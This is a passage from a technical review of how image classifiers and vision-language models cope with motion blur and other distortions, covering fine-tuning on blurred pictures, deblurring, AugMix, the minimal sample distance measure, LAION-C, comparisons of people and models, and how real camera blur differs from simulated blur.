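A network could cope with blur by learning to produce the same internal features for a blurred picture as for a sharp one. Vasiljevic and colleagues looked for this at five depths in VGG-16. At each position, they counted how many features were active for the sharp version of an example picture but zero for the blurred version, or the reverse.

In the original network, the two versions differed at every depth. In the fine-tuned network, they still differed in the early layers but became similar in the last layers examined. The team suggests that an early layer may cover too small a neighbourhood to recognise blur, or that blur may be easier to ignore once the features describe parts of objects rather than edges.

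Gao and colleagues did not find the same change in their transformer. They described the activity near its output as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 10 points but barely changed the similarity between the features of a sharp picture and those of its blurred version. It did make recognition faster, in that the correct class became the most probable one at an earlier layer.

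The two results may not conflict. VGG-16 trained for three passes over more than a million pictures, while the transformer trained on only 10,000, so the transformer's features may not have needed to change much. The results also rely on different measures of similarity. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat blur-invariant features as the established explanation for why this training works.

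### Deblurring the picture first

A designer can also leave the classifier unchanged and sharpen the picture before classifying it. This usually means estimating the blur kernel and then reversing its effect. Estimating the kernel is difficult, so Vasiljevic and colleagues tested the best case by giving the deblurring method the true kernel. They used heavy defocus and ten test pictures per class.

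| Method | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network, sharp pictures | 90.6% |
| Original network, blurred pictures | 61.6% |
| Original network, pictures deblurred with the true kernel | 87.0% |
| Network trained on several strengths of defocus, blurred pictures | 87.2% |
| Network trained on this exact defocus, blurred pictures | 88.3% |

Training on images with a range of blur worked as well as deblurring and didn't require knowing the blur kernel. It was also much faster to use, since deblurring took about four minutes per image on a graphics processor of the time.

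The 87.0% also supports the earlier conclusion. The classifier in that row had never trained on blur, yet it recovered most of its accuracy after deblurring. Deblurring cannot add information about the scene beyond general knowledge of what pictures look like, so most of the information needed for classification must have survived the blur. Deblurring would be harder on real photographs, because the simulated pictures contained no sensor noise apart from the rounding of pixel values.

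Two other studies made similar comparisons for motion blur. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification*, blurred the pictures of Caltech-256, a collection of 257 classes, with straight kernels of varying length and angle. Deblurring sometimes helped a network trained on clear pictures, but a network trained and tested on blurred ones was much more accurate. In object detection, Sayed and Brostow deblurred pictures with a neural network that needs no kernel. This made the pictures easier for people to interpret but only partly improved detection, and it slowed the system twelvefold.

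Faster deblurring methods have appeared since, so computing time may be less of a problem today. Deblurred pictures also have flaws of their own, which a classifier trained on ordinary photographs has not seen either, and this problem is harder to avoid.

### Entropy under blur

Blur also made the network less certain. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

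$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and about 6.9 when all 1,000 classes are equally likely. A value of $H$ corresponds to an even split among $e^H$ classes.

| Picture | Original network | Trained on sharp and defocused pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Moderate defocus | 2.61 | 1.36 |
| Heavy defocus | 3.80 | 1.66 |

Heavy defocus raised the original network's average entropy from the equivalent of about 3 equally likely classes to about 45. After fine-tuning, the average for the same pictures was equivalent to about 5. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that a camera system could request another picture when entropy is high.

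The original network's uncertainty rose along with its errors, unlike that of the cat-and-dog classifier in the bird example. This is an average over many pictures, so the network may still have made confident mistakes on some of them. It also does not show whether the network was calibrated under blur, meaning whether its predicted probabilities matched its actual accuracy.

High entropy alone does not show whether the pictures are too blurred to classify. Fine-tuning removed about four fifths of the increase from 1.12 to 3.80 without changing the test pictures, so most of that increase was model uncertainty. Only the remaining rise, from 1.12 to 1.66, could reflect missing detail.

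### Vision-language models under blur

Current vision-language models are trained on far larger and more varied image collections than VGG-16 was. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested such models on 49 kinds of distortion, most at three severities. Their main comparison covers nine open-weight models from four families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters each. Larger and newer models have come out since.

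The models answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. Most of the results below come from 869 questions in MMBench, a test of general visual understanding. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in points, for two of the model families under each blur.

| Blur | Models | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | InternVL3.5 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Zoom | InternVL3.5 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
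| Zoom | Qwen3-VL | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Frosted glass | InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Frosted glass | Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |

The motion kernels measured 5, 9 and 15 pixels. Zoom blur is also motion noise, since it imitates a camera moving towards the scene during exposure. It did more damage than ordinary motion blur at every severity, so a single figure for "motion" can hide large differences between types of movement.

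The 7.3-point loss is hard to compare with the 21.9 points that VGG-16 lost to camera shake, because the tests are very different. Choosing from a few written options is easier than naming one of 1,000 classes, and some of the questions can be answered without the picture. When Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures to measure this effect, the InternVL3.5 models lost about 47 points. The 7.3 points lost to the strongest motion blur are therefore about 16% of what the pictures had contributed to the score.

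The same calculation makes blur look worse on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures. The pictures added only about 12 points of accuracy there, and the strongest zoom blur removed 78% of that gain on average, compared with 25% on MMBench. Blur may do so much harm on MMMU-Pro because diagrams and charts contain small text and thin lines.

### Severity and actual difficulty

In the table, low-severity frosted-glass blur lowered MMBench scores more than high-severity blur in all four model families, the reverse of the expected order. Across the nine models, mild glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while strong darkening, which looks much worse to a person, lowered them by 1.6.

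Saxena and colleagues suspect that glass blur disturbs the arrangement of pixels within the small patches that these models take as input, while darkening leaves it intact. That would explain why glass blur does so much harm, but not why stronger glass blur does less harm. Programs usually imitate frosted glass by shuffling neighbouring pixels and smoothing the result, and the benchmark's settings list only the smoothing as getting stronger. Stronger smoothing may partly hide the jagged edges that the shuffling creates, which could explain why the harm decreases.

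They also counted how often a distortion reduced accuracy less at a stronger setting than at a weaker one, and found this in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. These figures probably overstate the problem, because even a tiny reversal counts. With 869 questions, a single answer changes accuracy by 0.1 points, so chance alone will produce reversals for many distortions that barely affect accuracy. The reversal for glass blur is too large and consistent to be explained by chance.

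For motion blur in the InternVL3.5 models, the order of difficulty was as expected. Severity remains a reasonable guide to difficulty within one kind of blur that varies only in length, but it is a poor guide across kinds. Severity labels describe how a picture looks to people, and difficulty also depends on what the model has trained on. For example, the VGG-16 trained only on heavy defocus did worst on sharp pictures.

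### Compressed models

Phones and robots often run compressed models, which have fewer parameters or store each one less precisely. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether such models are more sensitive to blur by applying a mild Gaussian blur to 100 pictures that two compressed models had both handled correctly when sharp.

| Model | Sharp | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
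| SmolVLM2, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion, stored in 4 bits | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion, full precision | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion, full precision | 81% | 77% |

Each of the two compressed models lost 3 points, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 7 points. Erol found no significant difference between them and uses the comparisons with the other two models only to indicate the direction of any difference.

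The comparison may still overstate the apparent benefit of full precision. Erol selected pictures on which the two compressed models scored 100%, so blur could only lower their scores. The full-precision model started at 97%, so gains on some pictures could offset losses on others. The result is consistent with compression making models more sensitive to blur, but also with compression having no effect. The blur kernel measured only 5 by 5 pixels, so the test also provides little evidence about the longer smears that motion produces.

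### Blurred training pictures for reading instruments

*VLM-RobustBench* and Erol tested models as released. *CAD2DMD-SET* (Valente, Dehban and Ventura, 2025) tested whether training on blurred pictures still helps a large vision-language model. The model had to read digital measuring devices, such as multimeters and blood pressure monitors, in pictures like those from a head-mounted camera, where motion blur is common.

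They rendered 3D models of six devices, put random readings on the displays and pasted the devices into photographs of rooms. They blurred some of the devices with a motion kernel of random size and direction. They then fine-tuned InternVL2.5-26B on 10,000 of these synthetic images, once with motion blur in about 20% of them and once with none, and tested both versions on 1,000 real photographs.

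| Fine-tuning | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9 |
| Synthetic pictures without motion blur | 88.9 |
| Synthetic pictures, about 20% with motion blur | 95.2 |

Adding blur raised the score by 6.3 points and removed more than half of the remaining shortfall. Unlike the 2016 experiment, this one tested on real photographs, so the benefit of simulated blur carried over to them. The team did not report separate scores for blurred and sharp photographs, so some of the gain may have come from the sharp ones, just as Cutout improved accuracy on whole images.

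The score measures how many characters one would have to change to turn the model's answer into the correct text, relative to length, rather than the share of readings that are correct. If the correct text is "The digital display conveys a TEMPO reading of 30 BPM.", which has 54 characters, an answer with one wrong digit still scores about 98. Much of the increase from 32.9 to 88.9 may therefore come from the model learning how to phrase its answers.

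When Valente and colleagues asked for a single number or unit, the model fine-tuned with blur gave the right number 61.4% of the time, compared with 50.8% before fine-tuning. They did not report this figure for the version trained without blur, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the blurred images.

Severe motion blur still caused errors after fine-tuning. On a typical digital display, a 6 and an 8 differ by a single short stroke. Blur longer than that stroke can make the two digits nearly indistinguishable, even though the device remains easy to recognise.

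## Distortions left out of training

Training a network on camera shake also helped it with straight-line motion, which looks similar. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested whether training on distorted pictures also helps with other kinds of distortion, and compared the networks with people.

### Networks trained on all distortions but one

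In twelve laboratory experiments, each on a different distortion, people labelled pictures 82,880 times. The pictures came from part of ImageNet, sorted into 16 everyday classes such as dog, car and chair, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. Each picture appeared for only a fifth of a second and was followed by a noise pattern. The short display and the noise limit how much the brain can reprocess a picture, which makes the comparison with people fairer to networks that process it in a single pass.

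Three networks trained on ordinary photographs, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152, kept up with people when only the colours changed. They fell slightly behind at low contrast and far behind under blur, noise and rotation. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture "bottle". People were still right 50–60% of the time at a noise level that reduced all three networks to guessing, as Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) point out in their review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*

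The 2018 team then trained ResNet-50-type networks from scratch on distorted pictures. A network trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin, but the benefit rarely carried over to other distortions. Uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

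Training on uniform noise together with one other distortion raised accuracy on a few of the remaining distortions. These networks also trained for twice as long, which may explain most of the improvement.

Finally, the team trained networks on every distortion except one kind of noise. These networks reached high accuracy on the eight distortions in their training, but only 11 to 14% on the missing one. A network trained on that noise scored above 70% on it, so the pictures held enough information and most of the failure was model uncertainty. The test only ever left out noise, so it does not show how a network trained on everything except blur would handle blur.

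Geirhos and colleagues conclude that nobody can train on every distortion, because the space of possible distortions is "literally unlimited". Their conclusion supports the weaker reading of the survey's claim, and it applies to noise and occlusion as much as to motion.

They also argue that broad generalisation must be possible, because people recognised objects under many manipulations they had never met before. Their example is someone at a carnival who has never seen a shower of confetti but can still recognise what is behind it. But people have spent years looking through rain, dirt and dim light, so a network trained only on clean photographs starts with much less relevant experience.

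### AugMix

Hendrycks and colleagues took such failures as a sign that networks memorise the particular distortion they train on. They designed AugMix to give a network more variety. It alters each training picture in three steps:

1. Make three copies of the picture and pass each through its own chain of one to three operations. AugMix draws the operations at random from a short list, which includes rotating, shifting and reducing the number of colour levels. It also varies their strength.
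2. Average the three altered copies, using random weights that sum to 1.
3. Blend the result with the original picture in a random proportion.

If $c_i(x)$ is the copy that comes out of chain $i$, the new picture is

$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

where $w_i$ are the weights from the second step and $m$ is the share of the original. A long chain of operations soon makes a picture unrealistic. Blending several short chains adds variety and keeps the result close to the original.

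AugMix also penalises a network whose prediction changes when the picture is altered. For each picture it makes two altered versions, which gives three sets of class probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $M$. The training loss includes a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\sum_j p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{M_j}$$

where $j$ runs over the classes. This term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if all three predictions agree. It reaches log 3, about 1.1, if the network is certain of a different class each time.

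The team removed every operation that overlaps with the benchmark's 15 distortions, so AugMix uses no blur, noise, contrast or brightness changes. AugMix still lowered the average error of four networks on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%, whereas Cutout slightly raised it. On CIFAR-100-C the error fell from 55.6% to 38.3%. It fell for every distortion at every severity, including motion blur.

Although this looks like the broad generalisation that the 2018 networks lacked, the operations left in training may still produce distortions similar to the named ones that were removed.

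### Why shifted copies help against motion blur

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested that possibility with motion blur. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single type of operation and none with blur, overlaying randomly varied copies of each picture as AugMix does. The networks trained with geometric operations, such as shifts, did much better on motion-blurred pictures than a network trained without them, while those trained with colour changes did no better.

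The reason is that motion blur is itself an average of shifted copies, eight of them for an 8-pixel blur. AugMix can blend four, namely the original and the three altered copies. If these have equal weights and lie 0, 2, 4 and 6 pixels along, the blend treats vertical stripes almost exactly as the blur does:

| Period of the stripes | Contrast left after an 8-pixel blur | Contrast left after blending four shifted copies |
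|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 90% | 91% |
| 16 pixels | 64% | 65% |
| 8 pixels | 0% | 0% |
| 6 pixels | 22%, light and dark swapped | 25%, light and dark swapped |
| 4 pixels | 0% | 0% |
| 2 pixels | 0% | 100% |

Only the finest stripes reveal the blend. A network that trains on such pictures in effect trains on motion blur, even without an explicit blur operation.

Such close matches are rare. AugMix draws from nine operations, so all three chains consist only of horizontal shifts in about one picture in 14,000. Blends of shifts with small rotations or colour changes also resemble blur, but less closely. AugMix can therefore help for this reason only if a network can learn from a few similar examples among many dissimilar ones.

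### Minimal sample distance

Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that gives credit for rare matches. They start from the last hidden layer of a classifier that has trained with only standard augmentation. For any operation $t$, they measure how much it changes the features $\hat f$ in that layer, averaged over a fixed set of pictures:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right]$$

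Two operations count as similar if they push the features in a similar direction by a similar amount, whatever they do to individual pixels. The minimal sample distance compares the average effect of a distortion $c$ with the closest of many randomly drawn augmentations $A$:

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A}\left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\right\rVert$$

Suppose there is only one feature, and motion blur shifts it by 10 on average. If four sampled augmentations shift it by 0, 1, 2 and 9, the minimal sample distance is 1. The average shift of the four augmentations is 3, so comparing averages would give a distance of 7.

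They checked the choice of the minimum by training networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which replaces random pixels, and testing them on impulse noise. The distance between averages grew steadily as the share of impulse noise in training fell. The error and the minimal sample distance both stayed low until that share was almost zero, so a small number of examples with impulse noise was enough to keep the error low.

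AugMix shows the same pattern. Training normally produces about 5 million alterations, but training on a random 1,000 of them worked equally well. Using only the alterations closest to the test distortions improved accuracy by just 1 point over ordinary AugMix, while using only the most distant ones lowered it by about 5 points. Adding unrelated alterations to a training set therefore lowers accuracy little, as long as the set still includes ones similar to the test distortions.

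For the main test, they trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine operations used in AugMix. For each of the 15 distortions in CIFAR-10-C, they ranked these augmentation schemes by minimal sample distance and by error, then computed the correlation between the two rankings.

| Distortion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.83 |
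| Zoom blur | 0.77 |
| Glass blur | 0.69 |
| Fog | 0.68 |
| Pixelation | 0.35 |
| JPEG compression | 0.33 |
| Brightness | 0.27 |

The correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions, all except those in the last three rows. The team suspects that brightness varies too much between pictures for their features to represent it well.

Variety alone could explain some of this correlation. A scheme with more operations is more likely to produce a close match, so its minimal distance tends to be smaller, and variety may help a network for other reasons. The results for individual operations are harder to explain by variety. Including horizontal shifts brought a scheme closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise. Including solarisation, which inserts bright pixels, did the opposite.

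The measure also suggests why training on salt-and-pepper noise did not help with uniform noise, even though people find them similar. The relevant similarity is in a network's features, and it may not match what people perceive. Glass blur, for example, behaved more like noise than like the other blurs for the augmentations that Mintun and colleagues studied, probably because it shuffles neighbouring pixels.

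### ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar

If AugMix and similar methods succeed because their augmentations resemble the benchmark's distortions, they should do worse on distortions unlike those in the benchmark. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new distortions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. They did the same for CIFAR-10-C and named the new test sets ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar.

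They selected the distortions before seeing how any augmentation method performed. They also adjusted the severities so that a network with standard training made about as many errors on the new sets as on the old ones. Any increase in error from the old sets to the new ones is therefore specific to the augmentation method.

| Method | What it does to training pictures | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the gain kept |
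|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Usual augmentation only | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | Applies combinations of operations chosen for accuracy on clean pictures | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Repaints pictures in another style | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| AugMix | Blends chains of operations | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | Adds noise to a square | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
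| ANT | Adds noise that a second network learns to make harmful | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | Alters a network's internal version of the picture | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | Combines both | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

The last column shows each method's improvement on ImageNet-C-bar divided by its improvement on ImageNet-C, both relative to standard training. This ratio is only approximate for the last three methods because their networks came from other teams and had different training settings.

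Every method lost part of its advantage on distortions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian kept only about an eighth of its gain on the other distortions, while AugMix kept well over half. Patch Gaussian adds noise in a square, which resembles the noise distortions in ImageNet-C and little else, whereas AugMix produces a wider range of alterations.

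The results on the small CIFAR-10 pictures were similar. Standard training gave an error of 27% on both sets. With AutoAugment, the error rose from 19.4% on one set to 21.0% on the other. It rose from 11.1% to 16.0% with AugMix and from 17.0% to 23.8% with Patch Gaussian.

Five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as their design or larger training sets, did not consistently do worse on the new distortions. A small vision transformer had a lower error rate on ImageNet-C-bar (41.1%) than on ImageNet-C (44.5%). The new distortions are therefore unlikely to be simply harder.

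Average errors do not show how widely results varied between the new distortions. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on one regular wave pattern from 79% to 48%. On one of the two sparkle patterns, the error was 77% after standard training and between 74% and 77% with every other method.

CIFAR-10-C-bar also contains a type of motion noise, circular motion blur, which smears a picture around a point. AugMix halved the error on it, from 11.8% to 5.9%, while Patch Gaussian raised it to 12.8%. The shifted-copies explanation predicts this, because AugMix also blends rotated copies of a picture, and a circular blur is an average of rotated copies. AugMix therefore already produced something close to this distortion, although it was new to the benchmark.

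Augmentation is still the main approach to unfamiliar distortions, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), and later methods extend the mixing in AugMix to styles, spatial changes and frequencies. Some researchers now guard against accidental overlap between training augmentations and test distortions. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), a paper on detecting abnormal images, trains one classifier with a full set of augmentations and another without those that resemble its test distortions. It bases its conclusions about robustness on the second classifier, although that classifier still trains on blur and noise, which may also improve its robustness.

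### LAION-C: new distortions for models trained on web images

Hendrycks and Dietterich could keep their 15 distortions out of training because ImageNet consists mostly of clean photographs. Many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of web pictures, and nobody removes the blurred ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests these models on unfamiliar distortions.

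They searched LAION-400M, a widely used web collection, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, weather effects and compression like those in ImageNet-C. On a standard measure of distance between sets of image features, ImageNet-C was about 40 from the web pictures, and their own new test set was about 70.

LAION-C contains six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, each at five severities:

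- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each replaced by another picture of similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws it as short, slanted strokes.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colours.
- Luminance checkerboard makes the squares of a grid alternately lighter and darker.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other pictures.

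Shapes and stickers are forms of occlusion, and severe ones. They hide between 62% and 93% of the object, depending on the severity.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with the vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The pictures belong to 16 broad classes. Nineteen people each labelled 600 pictures and had 2.5 seconds to view each one. EVA-G and ViT-H in the table are large vision transformers. ViT-H was first trained on two billion captioned web pictures, and the last column shows its accuracy after further training on the LAION-C distortions.

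| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | ViT-H | ViT-H, trained on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
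| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Averaged over the six distortions, EVA-G scored 67.5%, the best person 55.2%, GPT-4o 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and the average person 47.0%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Large models thus do far better on these unfamiliar distortions than the older type of network, and the best of them do better than people.

The lead over people comes mostly from the checkerboard and the two kinds of occluder. Li and colleagues suspect that when so much of the object is hidden, models identify some classes from the background, such as water around a boat. EVA-G also learned partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, so covered regions were not entirely new to it. Its results on shapes and stickers are therefore weak evidence that it recognises the hidden object itself better than people do.

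The last column shows that unfamiliarity with a distortion still lowers accuracy. Training on the exact distortions raised ViT-H's average accuracy from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Training therefore recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to the distortions, and that part of the loss was due to model uncertainty. In 2018, networks scored 11 to 14% on a type of noise left out of their training, while a specialised network scored over 70% on the same noise. The distortions differ too much for a direct comparison, but models no longer necessarily perform close to chance on distortions they have not trained on.

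### Does web training teach robustness or only more distortions?

A model may do well on blurred pictures because it has learned to generalise or because its training set contained many blurred pictures. Researchers have tested these explanations on CLIP, but mostly with drawings and other changes of style.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes retraining CLIP without the web pictures most similar to the test pictures. The retrained model lost little accuracy and still generalised much better than comparable networks trained on ImageNet.

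*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) objects that many drawings and paintings remained in that training set, even if none of them closely matched a test picture. When CLIP was trained on 57 million natural photographs, with all such pictures removed, it did much worse on drawings and paintings. Much of the original success therefore depended on training with that kind of picture.

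These findings agree with those of Mintun and colleagues. A model needs some training examples of the same general kind as the test pictures, but not near-copies of them. Settling the question for motion would require removing blurred photographs from a web collection in the same way, which neither experiment did.

The failures of recent vision-language models fit this account as well. Saxena and colleagues tested nine main models on 133 altered versions of MMBench, and each model lost more than a tenth of its original accuracy on at most 10% of them. The worst alterations, which included resampling and elastic stretching, lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded distortions at their highest severity. This may be because blurred photographs are common on the web and upside-down ones are rare, but Saxena and colleagues did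 not examine the models' training data.

### People and models since 2018

The gap that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 has largely closed in average accuracy, but people still do better under strong blur. Much of the gap had already closed by 2021, when Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including new versions of the earlier distortions (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*). The best models matched or exceeded people on most of the sets.

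Larger training sets made the biggest difference. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a small vision transformer trained on about 1 million, even though the transformer had a more powerful design.

A 2021 study found that transfer can also occur between distortions that seem unrelated. Three networks trained with crops, colour changes and Gaussian blur did unusually well on uniform noise, which was not in their training. Ordinary networks trained with the same augmentations did equally well, so the team attributed the result to the augmentations. The poor transfer to new noise found in 2018 was therefore not a fixed property of neural networks.

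Equal accuracy does not mean that models and people find the same pictures hard. The team measured this with error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Even for the best models, consistency with people was only about half of that between two people. Li and colleagues still found low values on LAION-C, between 0 and about 0.4. Pictures that people find easy are therefore a poor guide to where a model will fail.

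Strong blur remained the clearest exception in accuracy. None of the 52 models came close to people on heavily blurred pictures, according to Wichmann and Geirhos. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so the test did not favour them.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, returned to the 2021 pictures with a common scale of difficulty for all distortions. They took people's accuracy $a$ under each condition and converted it to $l = \log(a/(1-a))$, which spreads out values near 0 and 1. The score of a distortion is

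$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_d - \bar l_u}{s_u}$$

where $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_u$ are the averages for distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation for undistorted ones. A blur and a loss of contrast with the same score are equally hard for people, however different they look. The same method could put occlusion and motion blur on one scale, but the 2021 pictures include neither.

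The models usually did better than people on undistorted and very mildly distorted pictures, but people often did better under strong blur. The models included convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models such as CLIP. Xu and colleagues excluded conditions in which people could only guess, so the remaining pictures must have held usable information about the class. At least some of the models' errors on those pictures were therefore avoidable.

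The vision-language models in this comparison are older than current models, and only four people saw each condition. The blur was Gaussian, so it had no direction, unlike the blur from a moving camera.

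## Simulated blur and real camera motion

Almost all the motion-blur results so far come from synthetically blurred images. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe motion blur as the effect of a quickly moving camera, but Sayed and Brostow point out that ImageNet-C imitates it only with straight kernels. Saxena and colleagues still used simulated blur in 2026. Training on simulated blur is useful in practice only if it also helps with real camera blur.

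### What the camera adds up

*DeblurNVS* (2026), a method for creating new views of a scene from blurred pictures, gives the standard formula for how a sensor adds up light during an exposure:

$$I_{\text{blur}} = \frac{1}{T}\int_{t_0}^{t_0+T} I_{\text{sharp}}(t)\,dt$$

Here $T$ is the exposure time and $I_{\text{sharp}}(t)$ is the picture that an instantaneous exposure would give at time $t$. A single blur kernel gives the same result only if every point in the picture moves along the same path, which is not the case in most scenes.

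### Distance

A point that lies $X$ metres to the side of the camera's line of sight, at a distance of $Z$ metres, appears $fX/Z$ pixels from the centre of the picture, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If the camera moves sideways at speed $v$ for an exposure time $t$, $X$ changes by $vt$. The blur length in pixels is therefore

$$b = \frac{f\,v\,t}{Z}$$

A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving at 10 metres per second, travels 10 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure.

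| Distance of the object | Length of the blur |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 50 pixels |
| 5 m | 20 pixels |
| 20 m | 5 pixels |
| 50 m | 2 pixels |

A dog 5 metres away blurs across 20 pixels, and a house 50 metres away blurs across only 2. A 20-pixel kernel applied to the whole picture would blur the house far too much, and a 2-pixel kernel would leave the dog almost sharp, so an accurate simulation needs a different kernel for each distance.

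### Rotation and moving objects

Blur from camera rotation does not depend on how far away an object is. If the camera turns sideways by a small angle $\theta$, points near the centre of the picture shift by about $f\theta$ pixels. A turn of 0.02 radians, just over one degree, smears both the dog and the house over 20 pixels, so one kernel works fairly well. If the camera instead twists around its line of sight by the same angle, the centre stays sharp, while a point 500 pixels from the centre leaves an arc 10 pixels long.

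Simulations of such circular blur are also simplified. *CAR-Net* (2025), a method for removing it, trains on images blurred with an image editor's circular-blur filter. The paper lists what this filter leaves out, including changes in rotation speed, lens distortion and shutter behaviour. A rotating camera can also bring into view the side of an object, which a single flat picture does not contain.

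Objects may also move independently of the camera. A photographer who follows a running dog with the camera gets a fairly sharp dog in front of a streaked background. *GS-RealBlur* (2026) creates training pictures by moving a virtual camera through a reconstructed scene, but the scene must be static. To add moving objects, it cuts out blurred objects from nine categories in other datasets and pastes them in. The resulting pictures have different blur in different places, as real ones do.

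### Edges

At the edge of a moving object, a pixel records the object for part of the exposure and the background for the rest. If the object covers the pixel for a share $\alpha$ of the time, the pixel records

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{background}} + \alpha\,x_{\text{object}}$$

Suppose an object moves 8 pixels across a still background and covers one pixel for three eighths of the exposure. If the background has a brightness of 0.8 and the object 0.2, the pixel records 0.575.

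This is the formula for a half-transparent occluder, with $\alpha$ in place of the mask. Motion blur therefore includes some occlusion, and simulating it exactly requires knowing what is behind the object, which a sharp photograph does not show.

*Non-uniform Blur Kernel Estimation via Adaptive Basis Decomposition* (2021) approximates this mixing. The method divides each picture into a few segments, blurs each segment with its own kernel, and blurs the segment outlines before joining them. A network trained on 5,888 such pictures to estimate blur kernels generalised "remarkably well" to real photographs, according to the paper.

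### Bright lights, noise and row-by-row sensors

For *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (2022), Rim, Kim and colleagues built a system to compare real and simulated blur of the same scene. Two cameras shared one lens through a beam splitter. One took a blurred photograph with an exposure of 100 milliseconds, while the other took nine sharp ones of 5 milliseconds each. The team collected 13,358 real blurred photographs this way.

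Averaging the sharp photographs gives a simulated version of the blurred one. The team identified four main sources of difference:

- **Gaps between frames.** The nine sharp exposures cover less than half of the long one, so a moving light can appear as a row of separate dots instead of a streak. The team filled the gaps by computing intermediate frames, 65 in total.
- **Overexposed lights.** A sensor cannot record anything brighter than its maximum.
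- **Noise.** A real sensor adds noise to the blurred light, whereas averaging finished pictures smooths out the noise they already contain.
- **Processing in the camera.** Cameras do not store brightness in proportion to light. A pixel that receives white light for half of the exposure and none for the rest collects half of the maximum light. With a typical conversion curve, the file stores this as 0.73, but averaging the stored values 1 and 0 gives 0.5.

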